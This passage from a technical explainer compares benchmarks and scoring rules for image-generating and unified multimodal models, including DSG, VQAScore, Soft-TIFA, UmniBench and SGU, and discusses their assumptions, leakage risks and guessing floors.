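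Their remedy is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed the meaning of sentences by breaking them into simple statements. A language model first splits the prompt into the smallest facts that a picture could show. Each fact is an object, an object's attribute, a relation between two objects or a feature of the whole picture, such as bright lighting. The model turns each fact into one yes/no question and notes which questions depend on others. If the answer to a question is no, the answer to every question that depends on it also counts as no.

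Suppose the prompt is "a blue motorcycle next to a door", and the picture shows a door but no motorcycle. A careless reader might produce these answers:

| Question | Depends on | Reader's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a motorcycle? | – | No | No |
| Is the motorcycle blue? | Motorcycle | Yes | No |
| Is there a door? | – | Yes | Yes |
| Is the motorcycle next to the door? | Motorcycle, door | Yes | No |

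Three of the four raw answers are yes, so a simple count would give 0.75 to a picture without its main object. With the dependencies, the score is 0.25. In symbols, if *a_i* is 1 when the reader's answer to question *i* is yes and 0 when it is no, then

$$s_i = a_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} s_j, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where the parents of a question are the questions it depends on. For a question without parents, *s_i* is just *a_i*.

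Cho and colleagues also tried leaving out the dependent questions, which would give this picture 0.5. The choice hardly affected how well the scores followed people's ratings of whole images, but counting the dependent answers as no gave the best match with people on single questions.

The new questions were better than TIFA's. On 30 prompts, experts judged 96.5% of the new questions to be about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. They judged 97.5% to be free of duplication, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. Part of this second gap arises because TIFA is designed to include two questions about each element.

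### VQAScore: one question about the whole prompt

Splitting a prompt into questions can also lose its meaning. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", from which the method of Cho and colleagues produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" The answer to both would still be yes if the person on the phone were angry and the seated person happy.

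Lin and colleagues therefore leave the prompt whole. Their method, VQAScore, puts a single question to the reader: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The prompt takes the place of {text}. A reader of this kind produces its answer by giving a probability to each possible next word, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$$

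The method does not need a language model to write questions, so there are no missing or nonsensical questions. But a low score does not show which part of the prompt is missing from the picture. The method also needs a reader that gives access to its probabilities, which some commercial models do not. The score measures the reader's confidence, so 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the prompt is in the picture. A correct picture might score 0.6 because it is hard for the reader to interpret.

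### Soft-TIFA: one question per element, with probabilities

Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches for GenEval 2. Each of its 800 template-based prompts contains 3 to 10 "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, relations or numbers. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The templates also supply one question for each atom, so the questions cover the whole prompt.

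Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses the probability *p_i* that the reader gives to the correct answer to question *i*. TIFA treats a reader that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure in the same way, while Soft-TIFA keeps the difference. It combines the probabilities for an image in two ways, with an arithmetic mean (AM) and a geometric mean (GM):

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

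The arithmetic mean estimates how many of the atoms are right. The geometric mean falls sharply if any one probability is close to zero, and Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the whole prompt is right. With either mean, a model's final score is the ordinary average of its image scores.

### One picture, four scores

Take the prompt "a blue dog chasing a cat", which has four elements: the dog, the cat, the chase and the colour. Suppose the picture shows a brown dog chasing a cat, and the reader gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9 for the dog, 0.9 for the cat, 0.9 for the chase and 0.2 for the colour. These numbers are invented. If any probability above 0.5 counts as a right answer, the results are:

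| Rule | Calculation | Score | Similar question for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers, as in TIFA | 3/4 | 0.75 | How much of what the prompt asked for is there? |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4 | 0.725 | How much is there, allowing for doubt? |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/4) | 0.62 | How close is the picture to having everything right? |
| All or nothing, as in GenEval | One of four checks fails | 0 | Is everything right? |

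None of these scores is correct for every purpose. Someone who wants a rough illustration may be happy with three elements out of four, but someone who needs a blue dog for a children's book would reject the picture if the dog were the wrong colour. Kamath and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement at once by having annotators tick each correct atom and counting a picture as fully correct only if every atom was ticked.

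The geometric mean is the hardest to interpret. If the reader's probabilities were accurate and independent, the probability that the whole picture is right would be their product, not their geometric mean. The product is only about 0.15 here. With ten elements at 0.9 each, it is about 0.35, while the geometric mean is 0.9. This is consistent with the results for all eight models that Kamath and colleagues tested, where the geometric mean was higher than the human score for whole prompts. The geometric mean is better suited to comparing pictures than to estimating what share of prompts a model gets completely right.

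The geometric mean also depends heavily on how low a probability the reader assigns to a missing detail, so two readers that give the same answers can produce very different scores. If the probability for the colour were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the reader would still answer that the dog is not blue, and the share of right answers would stay at 0.75. The arithmetic mean would fall only to about 0.68, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.62 to 0.29.

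All four rules also treat the elements as equally important. If the dog were missing rather than the wrong colour, and the other probabilities stayed the same, none of the scores would change. The Davidsonian Scene Graph would distinguish the two cases, giving 0.75 for the wrong colour and 0.25 for the missing dog, because the colour and the chase both depend on the dog. VQAScore cannot be calculated from these four probabilities, because it comes from a separate question about the whole prompt.

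### What has to be true for the score to work

A high share of right answers shows that a picture matches its prompt only if, among other things, the questions cover the whole prompt. If an element is missing from the picture but no question mentions it, the score doesn't drop. Kamath and colleagues warn that a language model may leave such gaps when it writes questions for complicated prompts. Writing the questions from templates prevents gaps, but only for prompts that also come from templates, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", and few people ask for pictures like that.

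The questions must also be impossible to answer well without the picture. A reader that has never seen the picture can guess that a banana is yellow. A blue cow is a better test, because a guess based on ordinary cows would be wrong. Yes/no questions from a prompt have another weakness, which is that the answer is always yes if the picture is right. A reader that answered yes to everything would give every picture a perfect score under the Davidsonian Scene Graph. TIFA's second type of question, such as how many dogs there are, gives some protection against this.

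The questions must cover what matters to the person using the score. Here they cover prompt alignment, not visual quality. Ghosh and colleagues asked their annotators how realistic each object looked, but the GenEval score does not include realism.

Finally, the reader must be competent on the kind of pictures it sees. For yes/no questions where "yes" is the correct answer, a simple model shows why. Let *f* be the share of requested elements that are really in the pictures, *t* the rate at which the reader recognises things that are there, and *u* the rate at which it reports things that are missing. The expected share of right answers is

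$$\text{expected score} = f\,t + (1-f)\,u$$

With a perfect reader, *t* is 1 and *u* is 0, so the score equals *f*. An imperfect reader can still rank models correctly, as long as *t* is larger than *u* and both stay the same for every model. If they differ between models, the ranking may be wrong. Suppose model A includes 60% of the requested elements, and the reader has *t* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.2. The score is 0.65. Model B includes 70%, but its style is harder to read, so *t* drops to 0.85 while *u* stays at 0.2. Its score is 0.655, only 0.005 higher than model A's, although it includes 10 percentage points more of the requested elements.

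All five methods use an outside model to read the images. Only GenEval is self-contained even in the loose sense, because the other four use general vision-language models. One advantage of using an outside model is that the same one reads the images from every tested model.

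## How can a model test the images it makes itself?

A unified multimodal model can both draw pictures and answer questions about them, so it can test its own images without an outside reader. The benchmark then needs only prompts, questions and an answer key. Li and colleagues built UniEval on this idea in May 2025. The tested model draws four images for each prompt and answers every question about each image.

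An image model can lose marks because an outside reader misreads a good picture. If a unified model misreads its own picture, the error belongs to the model being tested, and Li and colleagues count it as part of the result. The drawback is that a self-score mixes reading ability with drawing ability, and every model has a different reader.

### UmniBench: draw a picture, then edit it twice

UmniBench, which Liu and colleagues released in December 2025, adds editing to this scheme. Each of its 533 cases has three stages, and in each stage the model makes an image and then answers questions about it. One case involves a pitcher and a glass:

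1. *Generation.* The model draws a chrome pitcher next to an empty, spherical glass with a glossy surface.
2. *Interaction.* The model edits its picture so that the pitcher pours water into the glass, which now has a rough matte surface.
3. *Counterfactual.* The model edits the picture again, replacing the water pitcher with a syrup pitcher of similar size. The syrup flows more slowly than the water did, and the glass now has a grainy wood texture.

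Each stage has up to three questions, written from the prompts. After the second stage, for example, one question could be what surface the glass has, and the right answer would be "matte". Of the nine questions in a full case, five are about what is directly visible, such as objects, colours and textures. The other four are about how the two things affect each other.

Liu and colleagues tried to stop models from answering without looking at the picture. Many of the edits go against common sense, such as giving a lion a red mane. The questions about interactions use abstract terms that the model can only understand by looking at the picture. In the lion example, the lion first hunts a zebra, but when an elephant replaces the lion, the correct outcome changes to peaceful coexistence.

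The score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. These are the results for eight unified models, in per cent and rounded to one decimal place:

| Model | Generation | Interaction | Counterfactual | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel-Think | 87.4 | 80.0 | 66.6 | 77.9 |
| Ovis-U1 | 91.0 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 80.6 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| BAGEL | 86.5 | 76.5 | 63.0 | 75.1 |
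| UniPic2 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 60.3 | 74.9 |
| OmniGen2 | 84.8 | 59.7 | 47.3 | 63.6 |
| OneCAT | 83.3 | 54.7 | 45.5 | 60.8 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 76.2 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 51.9 |

The eight models' average score falls from 84.7 in the generation stage to 68.8 and then 56.5. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the low counterfactual scores. Each edit starts from the picture the model made in the stage before, so failures and visual noise build up. Models are also trained mostly on pictures paired with plain descriptions, which rarely require them to work out what would happen and then draw it. A low counterfactual score is weak evidence of poor counterfactual reasoning, because the model may have started from a picture that was already wrong.

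In one case, GPT-4o drew a seed before it had sprouted and changed the word "GROW" in the picture to "WAIT", as the prompt required. OmniGen2 left the word unchanged and produced three nearly identical images, the last with a large dark patch.

Differences of two or three points in this table mean little. The project page for UmniBench (*Unified Understand and Generation Model Oriented Omni-dimensional Benchmark*) gives GPT-4o a score of 73.71 instead of the table's 76.49, which would move it from third place to fifth. Some of the 533 cases also probably have fewer than nine questions, because the percentages in the paper fit a total of 4,416 questions, and nine per case would make 4,797.

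OmniGen2, OneCAT and Lumina-DiMOO all score 39.96% on the fourth question, which is 213 right answers out of 533. The same arithmetic makes a copying error unlikely, because the three models' interaction averages are correct only if each model had 213 right answers. More likely, all three gave the same answer almost every time, or there was an earlier error in the marking.

### SGU: describe a picture, redraw it, then answer

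Zhang and colleagues call their protocol Self-Generative-Understanding (SGU). It starts from an existing picture that already has a question and a correct answer. The test has three steps:

1. The model describes the picture in detail, without seeing the question.
2. The model draws a new picture from the description alone.
3. The model answers the original question by looking at the new picture.

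Each step runs in a fresh session. Only the description passes from the first step to the second, and only the new picture passes from the second to the third. Otherwise the model could answer using information about the original picture left over from an earlier step.

Write *v* for the original picture, *q* for the question and *a* for the correct answer. *U* stands for the model when it interprets images and *G* for the same model when it draws. The score over *n* questions is

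$$s_{\text{SGU}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\text{Match}\big(U(G(U(v_i)),\,q_i),\;a_i\big)\Big]$$

*U*(*v*) is the description, *G*(*U*(*v*)) is the new picture, and the outer *U* answers the question about that picture. "Match" is the fixed rule for comparing this answer with the key.

A model that is bad at answering questions will get a low score even if its drawings are perfect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compute a relative score. They divide the SGU score by the model's accuracy on the original pictures:

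$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s_{\text{SGU}}}{s_{\text{base}}}$$

They tested six models on four sets of questions. MMStar and MMBench cover general perception and reasoning, MathVista covers diagrams and charts, and OCR-VQA requires reading the text in a picture. Each cell in this table gives the accuracy on the original pictures followed by the SGU score, to one decimal place. The last column gives the ratio of the two averages, calculated before rounding.

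| Model | MMStar | MMBench | MathVista | OCR-VQA | Average | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | 54.9 → 43.1 | 82.8 → 73.7 | 63.5 → 40.4 | 79.4 → 56.6 | 70.2 → 53.4 | 0.76 |
| BAGEL | 66.5 → 42.7 | 85.5 → 76.4 | 70.6 → 39.5 | 74.6 → 53.4 | 74.3 → 53.0 | 0.71 |
| Ovis-U1 | 60.6 → 43.1 | 83.7 → 75.1 | 68.9 → 41.8 | 79.0 → 34.7 | 73.1 → 48.7 | 0.67 |
| Show-o2 | 55.1 → 43.0 | 83.9 → 74.0 | 50.7 → 38.9 | 63.4 → 30.3 | 63.3 → 46.6 | 0.74 |
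| Janus-Pro | 47.8 → 39.3 | 76.9 → 68.2 | 41.3 → 32.5 | 69.3 → 37.5 | 58.8 → 44.4 | 0.75 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 60.7 → 38.3 | 86.1 → 72.0 | 67.3 → 37.4 | 81.3 → 28.7 | 73.9 → 44.1 | 0.60 |

Accuracy on the original pictures predicts the SGU score poorly. Of the six models, UniWorld-V1 answers OCR-VQA questions most accurately from the originals but least accurately after redrawing them. Redrawing lowers accuracy least on MMBench, where a rough likeness is often enough, and most on OCR-VQA and MathVista, where a single wrong word or number can change the answer.

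The wording of the instructions matters much less. On a sample of MMBench questions, Zhang and colleagues reworded the request for a description or a drawing, and OmniGen2's score stayed between 73.48 and 75.51.

### Does the loss come from the description or the drawing?

An SGU score can fall because the description left something out, the drawing was bad or the model misread the drawing. One way to separate these causes is to skip the drawing and have the model answer from its own description. On OCR-VQA, OmniGen2 scored 79.39 with the original pictures, 60.05 with only its descriptions and 56.59 with the full loop, so about 85% of the loss seems to occur before the model draws. For Janus-Pro, the three scores were 69.27, 49.50 and 37.45, so a little over 60% of the loss seems to occur before the drawing.

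The 256-token limit on the descriptions (a token is a word or part of a word) does not explain this. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit for Janus-Pro, its accuracy with descriptions alone rose only from 49.50 to 49.53.

A different experiment suggests that the drawing matters far more. On smaller samples, Zhang and colleagues replaced one step at a time with a stronger outside model. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the descriptions in one run, and Qwen-Image-2512 drew the pictures in another. The results for OCR-VQA were:

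| Model | Original pictures | Normal loop | Stronger describer | Stronger image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | 82.32 | 57.07 | 55.56 | 69.19 |
| BAGEL | 72.22 | 49.49 | 48.99 | 62.63 |
| Janus-Pro | 68.69 | 36.87 | 33.84 | 58.08 |
| Ovis-U1 | 78.28 | 33.84 | 35.86 | 68.69 |
| Show-o2 | 63.13 | 32.32 | 33.33 | 61.62 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 79.29 | 30.30 | 27.78 | 69.19 |

The stronger image generator recovered 12 of the 25 points OmniGen2 had lost, and nearly all of Show-o2's loss. If 85% of OmniGen2's loss had been beyond repair once the description was written, even a perfect image could have recovered only about 4 points.

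With that generator, both models with a description-only score also beat that score. OmniGen2 scored 69.19, up from 60.05, and Janus-Pro scored 58.08, up from 49.50. This is surprising, because the generator worked only from the description.

The difference in samples could be part of the explanation. The description-only scores appear to come from the full set of OCR-VQA questions, whereas the replacement test used a random sample. Zhang and colleagues report a sample of 200, though the percentages fit 198. With so few questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so differences of 9 points for both models are probably not just luck. OmniGen2 scored 3 points higher on the sample's original pictures than on the full set's, so the sample may be slightly easier for it, but Janus-Pro scored slightly lower on the sample.

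Another possibility is that the generator supplied knowledge that the description lacked. If a description mentions a cookery book but not the picture on its cover, an image generator that has learned what such covers look like might draw a saucepan, which could help the reader name the right genre. A picture also has to show details that a text can leave out. If a description doesn't give an object's colour, a model that reads it may answer that the colour is unknown, but the generator has to draw the object in some colour, and the most likely one is often right.

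These models may also be better at answering questions from pictures than from text. In that case, the description contained the answer, but the model missed it until a clear drawing made it easier to find. The description-only score would then underestimate how much information the description contained.

These explanations matter because Zhang and colleagues try to prove that the SGU score cannot exceed the accuracy on the original pictures. The proof assumes that the loop adds no useful evidence beyond what the model extracted from the original, so the model could already have answered any question that it can answer after the loop. An image generator that fills gaps from its own knowledge breaks this assumption. Zhang and colleagues accept that a redrawn picture may occasionally make a question easier, and they treat the original accuracy as a reference point instead of a guaranteed upper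 limit. None of the averages in their replacement tests exceeds it, but the average could hide many questions that the model answered correctly because the generator happened to guess a detail missing from the description.

Running the description-only test on the same 198 questions would remove the doubt about the samples. To find out whether the generator adds knowledge, researchers could remove the answer from each description by hand and see how often the redrawn picture still led to that answer.

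The stronger describer made little difference for any model, at most 3 points on OCR-VQA and about 4 on MathVista. This does not prove that the original descriptions were good enough, because a model that can't draw legible text won't benefit from a description that quotes more of it. A run with both replacements would show whether better descriptions help once the drawing is good.

There is clear evidence that UniWorld-V1's weakness is in drawing. On OCR-VQA, its descriptions matched the original pictures better than any other model's, as measured by CLIP, but its redrawn pictures were the least like the originals. With the stronger image generator, it closed a 27-point gap with OmniGen2. On MathVista, however, Show-o2 scored 41.41 with either generator. A low SGU score can therefore have different causes, depending on the model and the kind of question.

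### Do models read their own pictures better?

A model might leave cues in its pictures that only it can use, for example by always drawing a certain object in an odd way that it has learned to recognise. Its self-score would then be higher than its pictures deserve. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing models that had similar accuracy on the original pictures and having each answer questions about the other's pictures. They used a sample of 198 MMBench questions:

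| Models | A reads A's pictures | B reads A's pictures | A reads B's pictures | B reads B's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ovis-U1, B: UniWorld-V1 | 82.32 | 81.50 | 76.10 | 75.76 |
| A: Show-o2, B: BAGEL | 76.77 | 74.00 | 79.80 | 76.76 |
| A: OmniGen2, B: Janus-Pro | 73.74 | 70.68 | 73.00 | 67.17 |

On average, the models scored 75.4 on their own pictures and 75.8 on their partner's, so there is no sign that models generally do better on their own. But the sample is too small to rule out an advantage of a few points. Five of the six scores for a partner's pictures also don't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 198, which suggests that the runs did not all use exactly the same questions. The loop also lowers scores least on MMBench, and private cues might matter more on harder material such as text or diagrams.

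The test would also miss cues that both partners can use, and two models that learned from similar data may share such cues. Nor would it detect mistakes that a model makes both when drawing and when reading, because another model with the same blind spot would make them too.

### Are two models' self-scores comparable?

The same table shows why self-scores are a poor way to compare pictures. Show-o2 and BAGEL have almost the same self-score, 76.77 and 76.76. Yet BAGEL's pictures score higher whichever model reads them, by 3.0 points with Show-o2 and 2.8 with BAGEL, though the samples are small. Show-o2 seems to be better at reading pictures and BAGEL better at making them, and these differences cancel out in the self-scores.

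Self-scores exaggerate the difference between OmniGen2 and Janus-Pro. OmniGen2 leads by 6.6 points when each model reads its own pictures, but by only 3.5 when Janus-Pro reads both sets and 0.7 when OmniGen2 does. OmniGen2's better reading therefore seems to account for 47% to 89% of its lead, depending on which model reads both sets.

If one model reads the images from every model being tested, it makes mistakes at roughly the same rates for all of them. Error rates differ between models that score their own images, so a higher score can mean better pictures, more accurate reading or just a stronger tendency to give the expected answer.

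For some purposes this doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues want to know how well a model works as a whole, and a user who needs it to draw something and then reason about the drawing may want to know the same thing. But a self-score cannot show which of two models makes better pictures.

UmniBench has a second mode for that purpose, in which the tested model does only one of the jobs and fixed models do the rest. Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o to generate the first picture, FLUX.1-Fill to edit it and Qwen3-VL to answer the questions. To test an image generator, they replace only GPT-4o, so every generator is tested with the same editor and the same question-answering model.

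The results suggest that the score depends more on the reader than on the generator. Six readers scored between 36.07 and 75.14 with the same generator and editor, while six generators scored between 67.41 and 70.56 with the same editor and reader. Much of the readers' range comes from two weak older models, but even the best three readers are 8 points apart, more than twice the range for all six generators. This comparison understates the generator's effect a little, because the generator draws only the first of the three pictures. In that first stage alone, scores range from 77.97 to 85.62 across generators and from 40.51 to 86.83 across readers.

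These numbers should be treated with caution because some rows may contain copied values. Janus-Pro has exactly the same scores as a reader and as a generator (84.21, 66.64 and 55.14 in the three stages), although its partners were different in the two tests. PixArt-α and OneCAT also have identical scores in both editing stages, although the edits began from different pictures.

Fixed partners also limit how high a score can go, since a weak editor spoils good pictures. Liu and colleagues argue that the ranking of the models still holds. That is likely when the partners work equally well with every model's pictures, but not guaranteed. The choice of reader is also open to question, because Kimi-VL, another of the six readers, scored 8 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B in the same test.

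Li and colleagues run UniEval once with the tested model as the reader and once with an outside reader. They suggest taking the difference between the two scores as a sign of how well the model understands images.

The relative SGU score addresses the problem without an outside model by dividing each model's plain score by its accuracy on the original pictures. Janus-Pro ranks fifth of six on the plain score but second on the relative one. If the ratio is computed separately for each of the four question sets and then averaged, Janus-Pro ranks first, with 0.759 against 0.756 for OmniGen2.

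Janus-Pro's high relative score does not show that it draws well, because it had the lowest accuracy on the original pictures and so had the least to lose. The loop also doesn't reduce the accuracy a model gets from guessing. A model that guessed every answer would have about the same accuracy before and after, and a relative score close to 1. A model that reads photographs and real diagrams well may also read its own drawings less well, since they may be blurred or distorted. The relative score is useful for measuring how much accuracy a given model loses in the loop, but not for comparing different models directly.

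### Is UmniBench immune to data leakage?

Data leakage means that a model has seen the test material during training, so its score partly reflects memory. Liu and colleagues describe UmniBench's method as "inherently immune to the risk of data leakage". They are right about one form of leakage. No model can have memorised the correct answer for a particular picture, because the benchmark stores no test images and every model draws its own.

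But the prompts, questions and answers are the same for every model, and once they are public they can end up in training data, as with any other benchmark. A model that had learned that the right answer for the glass in the second stage is "matte" could give that answer whatever its picture showed. In principle, it could get a perfect score with blank images. Self-scoring makes this worse, because the model that may have memorised the answers also gives them. An outside reader that had memorised them would at least distort every model's score in a similar way.

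UmniBench's safeguards do not help against a model that has memorised the answer key, because they only make it harder to answer from common sense or clues in the question.

The prompts can also leak the answers, because the questions are based on them. The project page for UmniBench describes the test as "3-turn dialogue sessions". If the prompt is still in the model's context when it answers, the model can report a red mane because the prompt specified one, even if it drew a brown mane. SGU avoids this by starting a fresh session for each step.

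Memorised answers can also affect SGU scores, because SGU takes its questions from published benchmarks. A model that had memorised the answers would do well both before and after the loop, so its relative score would be close to 1.

A simple check would be to give the reader a blank picture, or one from a different case. Accuracy should then fall to the level of guessing, and anything above that would come from memory, common sense or clues in the questions. Writing new cases regularly would also help. *IMUG-Bench*, a test of conversations that mix text and images, includes questions whose correct answers depend on what the model produced earlier. A model can't memorise those answers in advance, but a fixed answer key written before the test is not enough to score them.

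### Similar loops that bring back an outside model

Other researchers have built similar loops but use an outside model in the scoring. In UniCycle (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the tested model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about it, as in UmniBench, but without any editing. The benchmark has 1,401 prompts and 2,968 questions. Some questions are open-ended, so a separate language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, compares each answer with the prompt and a reference answer. Qwen3 also wrote the questions, which human annotators then checked.

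UniCycle has a "soft" score, the average mark per question, and a "hard" score, the share of prompts for which every answer is right. BAGEL has a hard score of 36.6, Show-o2 36.1 and Janus-Pro only 9.9. On GenEval, where a fixed detector checks the pictures, Han and colleagues list Janus-Pro at 80 and BAGEL at 78. Janus-Pro may be bad at reading its own pictures, which could explain much of the contrast, but UniCycle's prompts are also more varied, and one wrong answer is enough to fail a prompt. UniCorn, a version of BAGEL that Han and colleagues trained partly on its own judgements of its pictures, has the highest hard score, 46.5.

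Unified-Bench, the test from *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, uses outside vision models to compare each of 100 original pictures with its redrawn version, and it includes no questions. Janus-Pro scores 82.77 on it, almost level with BAGEL's 83.48, but is almost 9 points behind in SGU. Two pictures can look much alike and still differ in the detail needed to answer a question, although Janus-Pro's weaker reading also lowers its SGU score.

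Unified-Bench also has four commercial language models choose between descriptions by different models, and their choices differ widely. In comparisons between the paper's own model and GPT-4o, GPT-4o as the grader chose the descriptions by the paper's model 89.4% of the time, while o4-mini, from the same company as GPT-4o, chose them only 21.2% of the time.

In *Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026), the tested model answers questions about an existing picture and draws a new one from that picture's caption. A fixed outside model then answers the same questions about the new picture, and the score depends on whether the two sets of answers agree. The answers can agree and still be wrong, for example if the tested model counts six people in a picture of five and then also draws six. Unison gives such cases a score of zero.

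## When is the answer right but the image poor, or the reverse?

Scores that come from questions can be wrong about a picture in both directions. Suppose a prompt asks for five people, so the stored answer to "How many people are there?" is five. When one model draws the picture and also counts the people in it, four things can happen:

| People in the picture | The model's count | Mark | Does the mark fit the picture? |
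|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Right | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | Wrong | No, the picture is good |
| 6 | 6 | Wrong | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | Right | No, the picture is bad |

A bad picture can also get full marks because the model guessed the answers, or because no question mentions what is wrong with it.

### Guessing and prior knowledge

A multiple-choice score includes some lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score *s* depends on *k* and the chance floor *c*:

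$$s = k + (1-k)\,c \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

This matters for SGU, the describe-and-redraw test, because guessing works as well after redrawing as before. The table below applies the correction to the results that Zhang and colleagues report for MMStar, with a chance floor of 25%. The last two columns give the share of the original accuracy that remains after redrawing, first without the correction and then with it.

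| Model | Original picture | Redrawn picture | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 47.80 | 39.27 | 82% | 63% |
| OmniGen2 | 54.93 | 43.07 | 78% | 60% |
| Show-o2 | 55.13 | 43.00 | 78% | 60% |
| Ovis-U1 | 60.60 | 43.07 | 71% | 51% |
| BAGEL | 66.47 | 42.67 | 64% | 43% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 60.67 | 38.33 | 63% | 37% |

Measuring accuracy above chance leaves the order of the models unchanged, but the relative losses are much larger. UniWorld-V1 keeps almost two thirds of its raw accuracy but only a little over a third of its accuracy above chance.

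A floor of 25% for random guessing is right if every question has four options. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced MMStar in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* and report a random-choice score of 24.6%, which is consistent with all or nearly all of the questions having four options.

The real floor may be a little higher, because models can sometimes work out an answer from the question alone. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, without pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 26.6% on MMStar and InternVL2-8B scores 29.2%. With a floor of 29.2%, UniWorld-V1 would keep only 29% of its accuracy above the floor, and Janus-Pro 54%. Zhang and colleagues report no run without pictures, so the right floor for each of their six models is unknown.

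MMStar's floor is unusually low by design. Chen and colleagues started with 22,401 questions from six older benchmarks and gave them to eight language models without the pictures. They dropped every question that more than two of the models answered correctly, which left 11,607, and then chose 1,500 by hand. Some of the older questions were very easy to answer without the pictures, such as one asking for the capital of Nebraska and another asking for the shape of a "round dirt circle".

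On other question sets, models can score higher without pictures. On MathVista, which Zhang and colleagues also used, random choice scores 17.9%, but one model in the 2024 study reached 29.4% without pictures. The six SGU scores on MathVista lie between 32.5% and 41.8%. The models differ, and the rules for accepting an answer may too, but the redrawn pictures may have contributed little to some of those scores.

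Newer models can answer many more questions without seeing the pictures. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models this way on questions from 18 benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions in many subjects.

The usual remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer blind. Yuan and colleagues removed 9,465 of 23,250 questions this way, and *DatBench* (2026) describes a similar filter that uses 27 models. After two more filters removed questions that were too easy or had faulty answers, the average score in MMGist was 20.3 percentage points lower. But the new ranking of 27 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the old one. As with the SGU scores, the easy marks had inflated the scores much more than they had changed the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was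 one exception, falling from 18th place to 22nd.

A filter of this kind finds only the clues that existing models already use. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a model on part of the test's text, without pictures, and tests it on the rest. On two benchmarks whose questions come from templates, this training raised the score without pictures by 17.9 and 13.1 points, because the model learned patterns in the questions and answers. On MMMU it learned little, although GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without pictures, probably mostly from general knowledge. Many tests for image generators also use templates, so their makers should probably run both the filter and the training check.

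A simpler step is to publish the blind score next to the normal one. Chen and colleagues call the difference the multi-modal gain:

$$\text{MG} = S_{\text{with pictures}} - S_{\text{without pictures}}$$

One measure of leaked test data is the amount by which a vision-language model, when not shown the pictures, outscores the language model it is built on. This measure can mislead. Monkey-Chat's leakage on MMStar is 17.6 points, because it scored 24.8% without pictures and its language model scored 7.2%. But 24.8% is about what guessing would give. The language model probably declined to answer many questions, while Monkey-Chat had learned to guess.

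### The same mistake in reading and drawing

Unison gives no marks to a model that miscounts five people as six and then draws six. Liu and colleagues call this failure "spurious consistency".

If *u* is the model's answer about the original picture, *g* is the outside judge's answer about the one that the model drew, and *a* is the correct answer, the rule amounts to

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[u_i = a_i \ \text{and}\ g_i = a_i\big]$$

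Without *a*, the rule could check only whether *u* equals *g*, and a model that made the same mistake in both would get a full score. If a model consistently confuses five with six, comparing its own outputs won't show the error, so the correct answer must come from outside the model. In Unison, it comes from people who checked that each caption matched its picture.

Unison's results also put an upper limit on how common spurious consistency is in two models. BAGEL answered 96.0% of the questions correctly about existing pictures, its own pictures were right on 82.5%, and both were right on 80.3%. It was therefore wrong both times on 1.8% of the questions (100 − 96.0 − 82.5 + 80.3). The same calculation gives 4.0% for UniWorld-V1. The true rates may be lower because two wrong answers need not be the same.

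If the mistakes in reading and drawing were unrelated, the figures would be about 0.7% and 2.3%. So the mistakes are related, though this could be partly because some questions are hard in both forms.

Models fail in both words and pictures much more often when the task is hard. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. In one task, the model sees, for example, three ducks and two birds, and must swap the numbers. BAGEL was right on 17.0% of these questions in words, 8.4% in pictures and 2.4% in both, so it failed both ways on 77%. On general-knowledge questions, it failed both ways on only 6% and was right in only one form on 42%.

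There is therefore particular reason to doubt self-scores on counting, at least for models like BAGEL. The evidence is indirect, because swapping two numbers is harder than counting and a model can fail twice in different ways.

A bad picture can pass when only the model's answer is checked against a key. If the correct answer is five and the model draws six people but counts five, its answer matches the key. Catching this mistake takes a different reader, which is one reason Unison has a separate judge for the drawn pictures. That judge may also miscount, so it is worth having a person check a sample of the pictures that passed.

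### Defects that no question asks about

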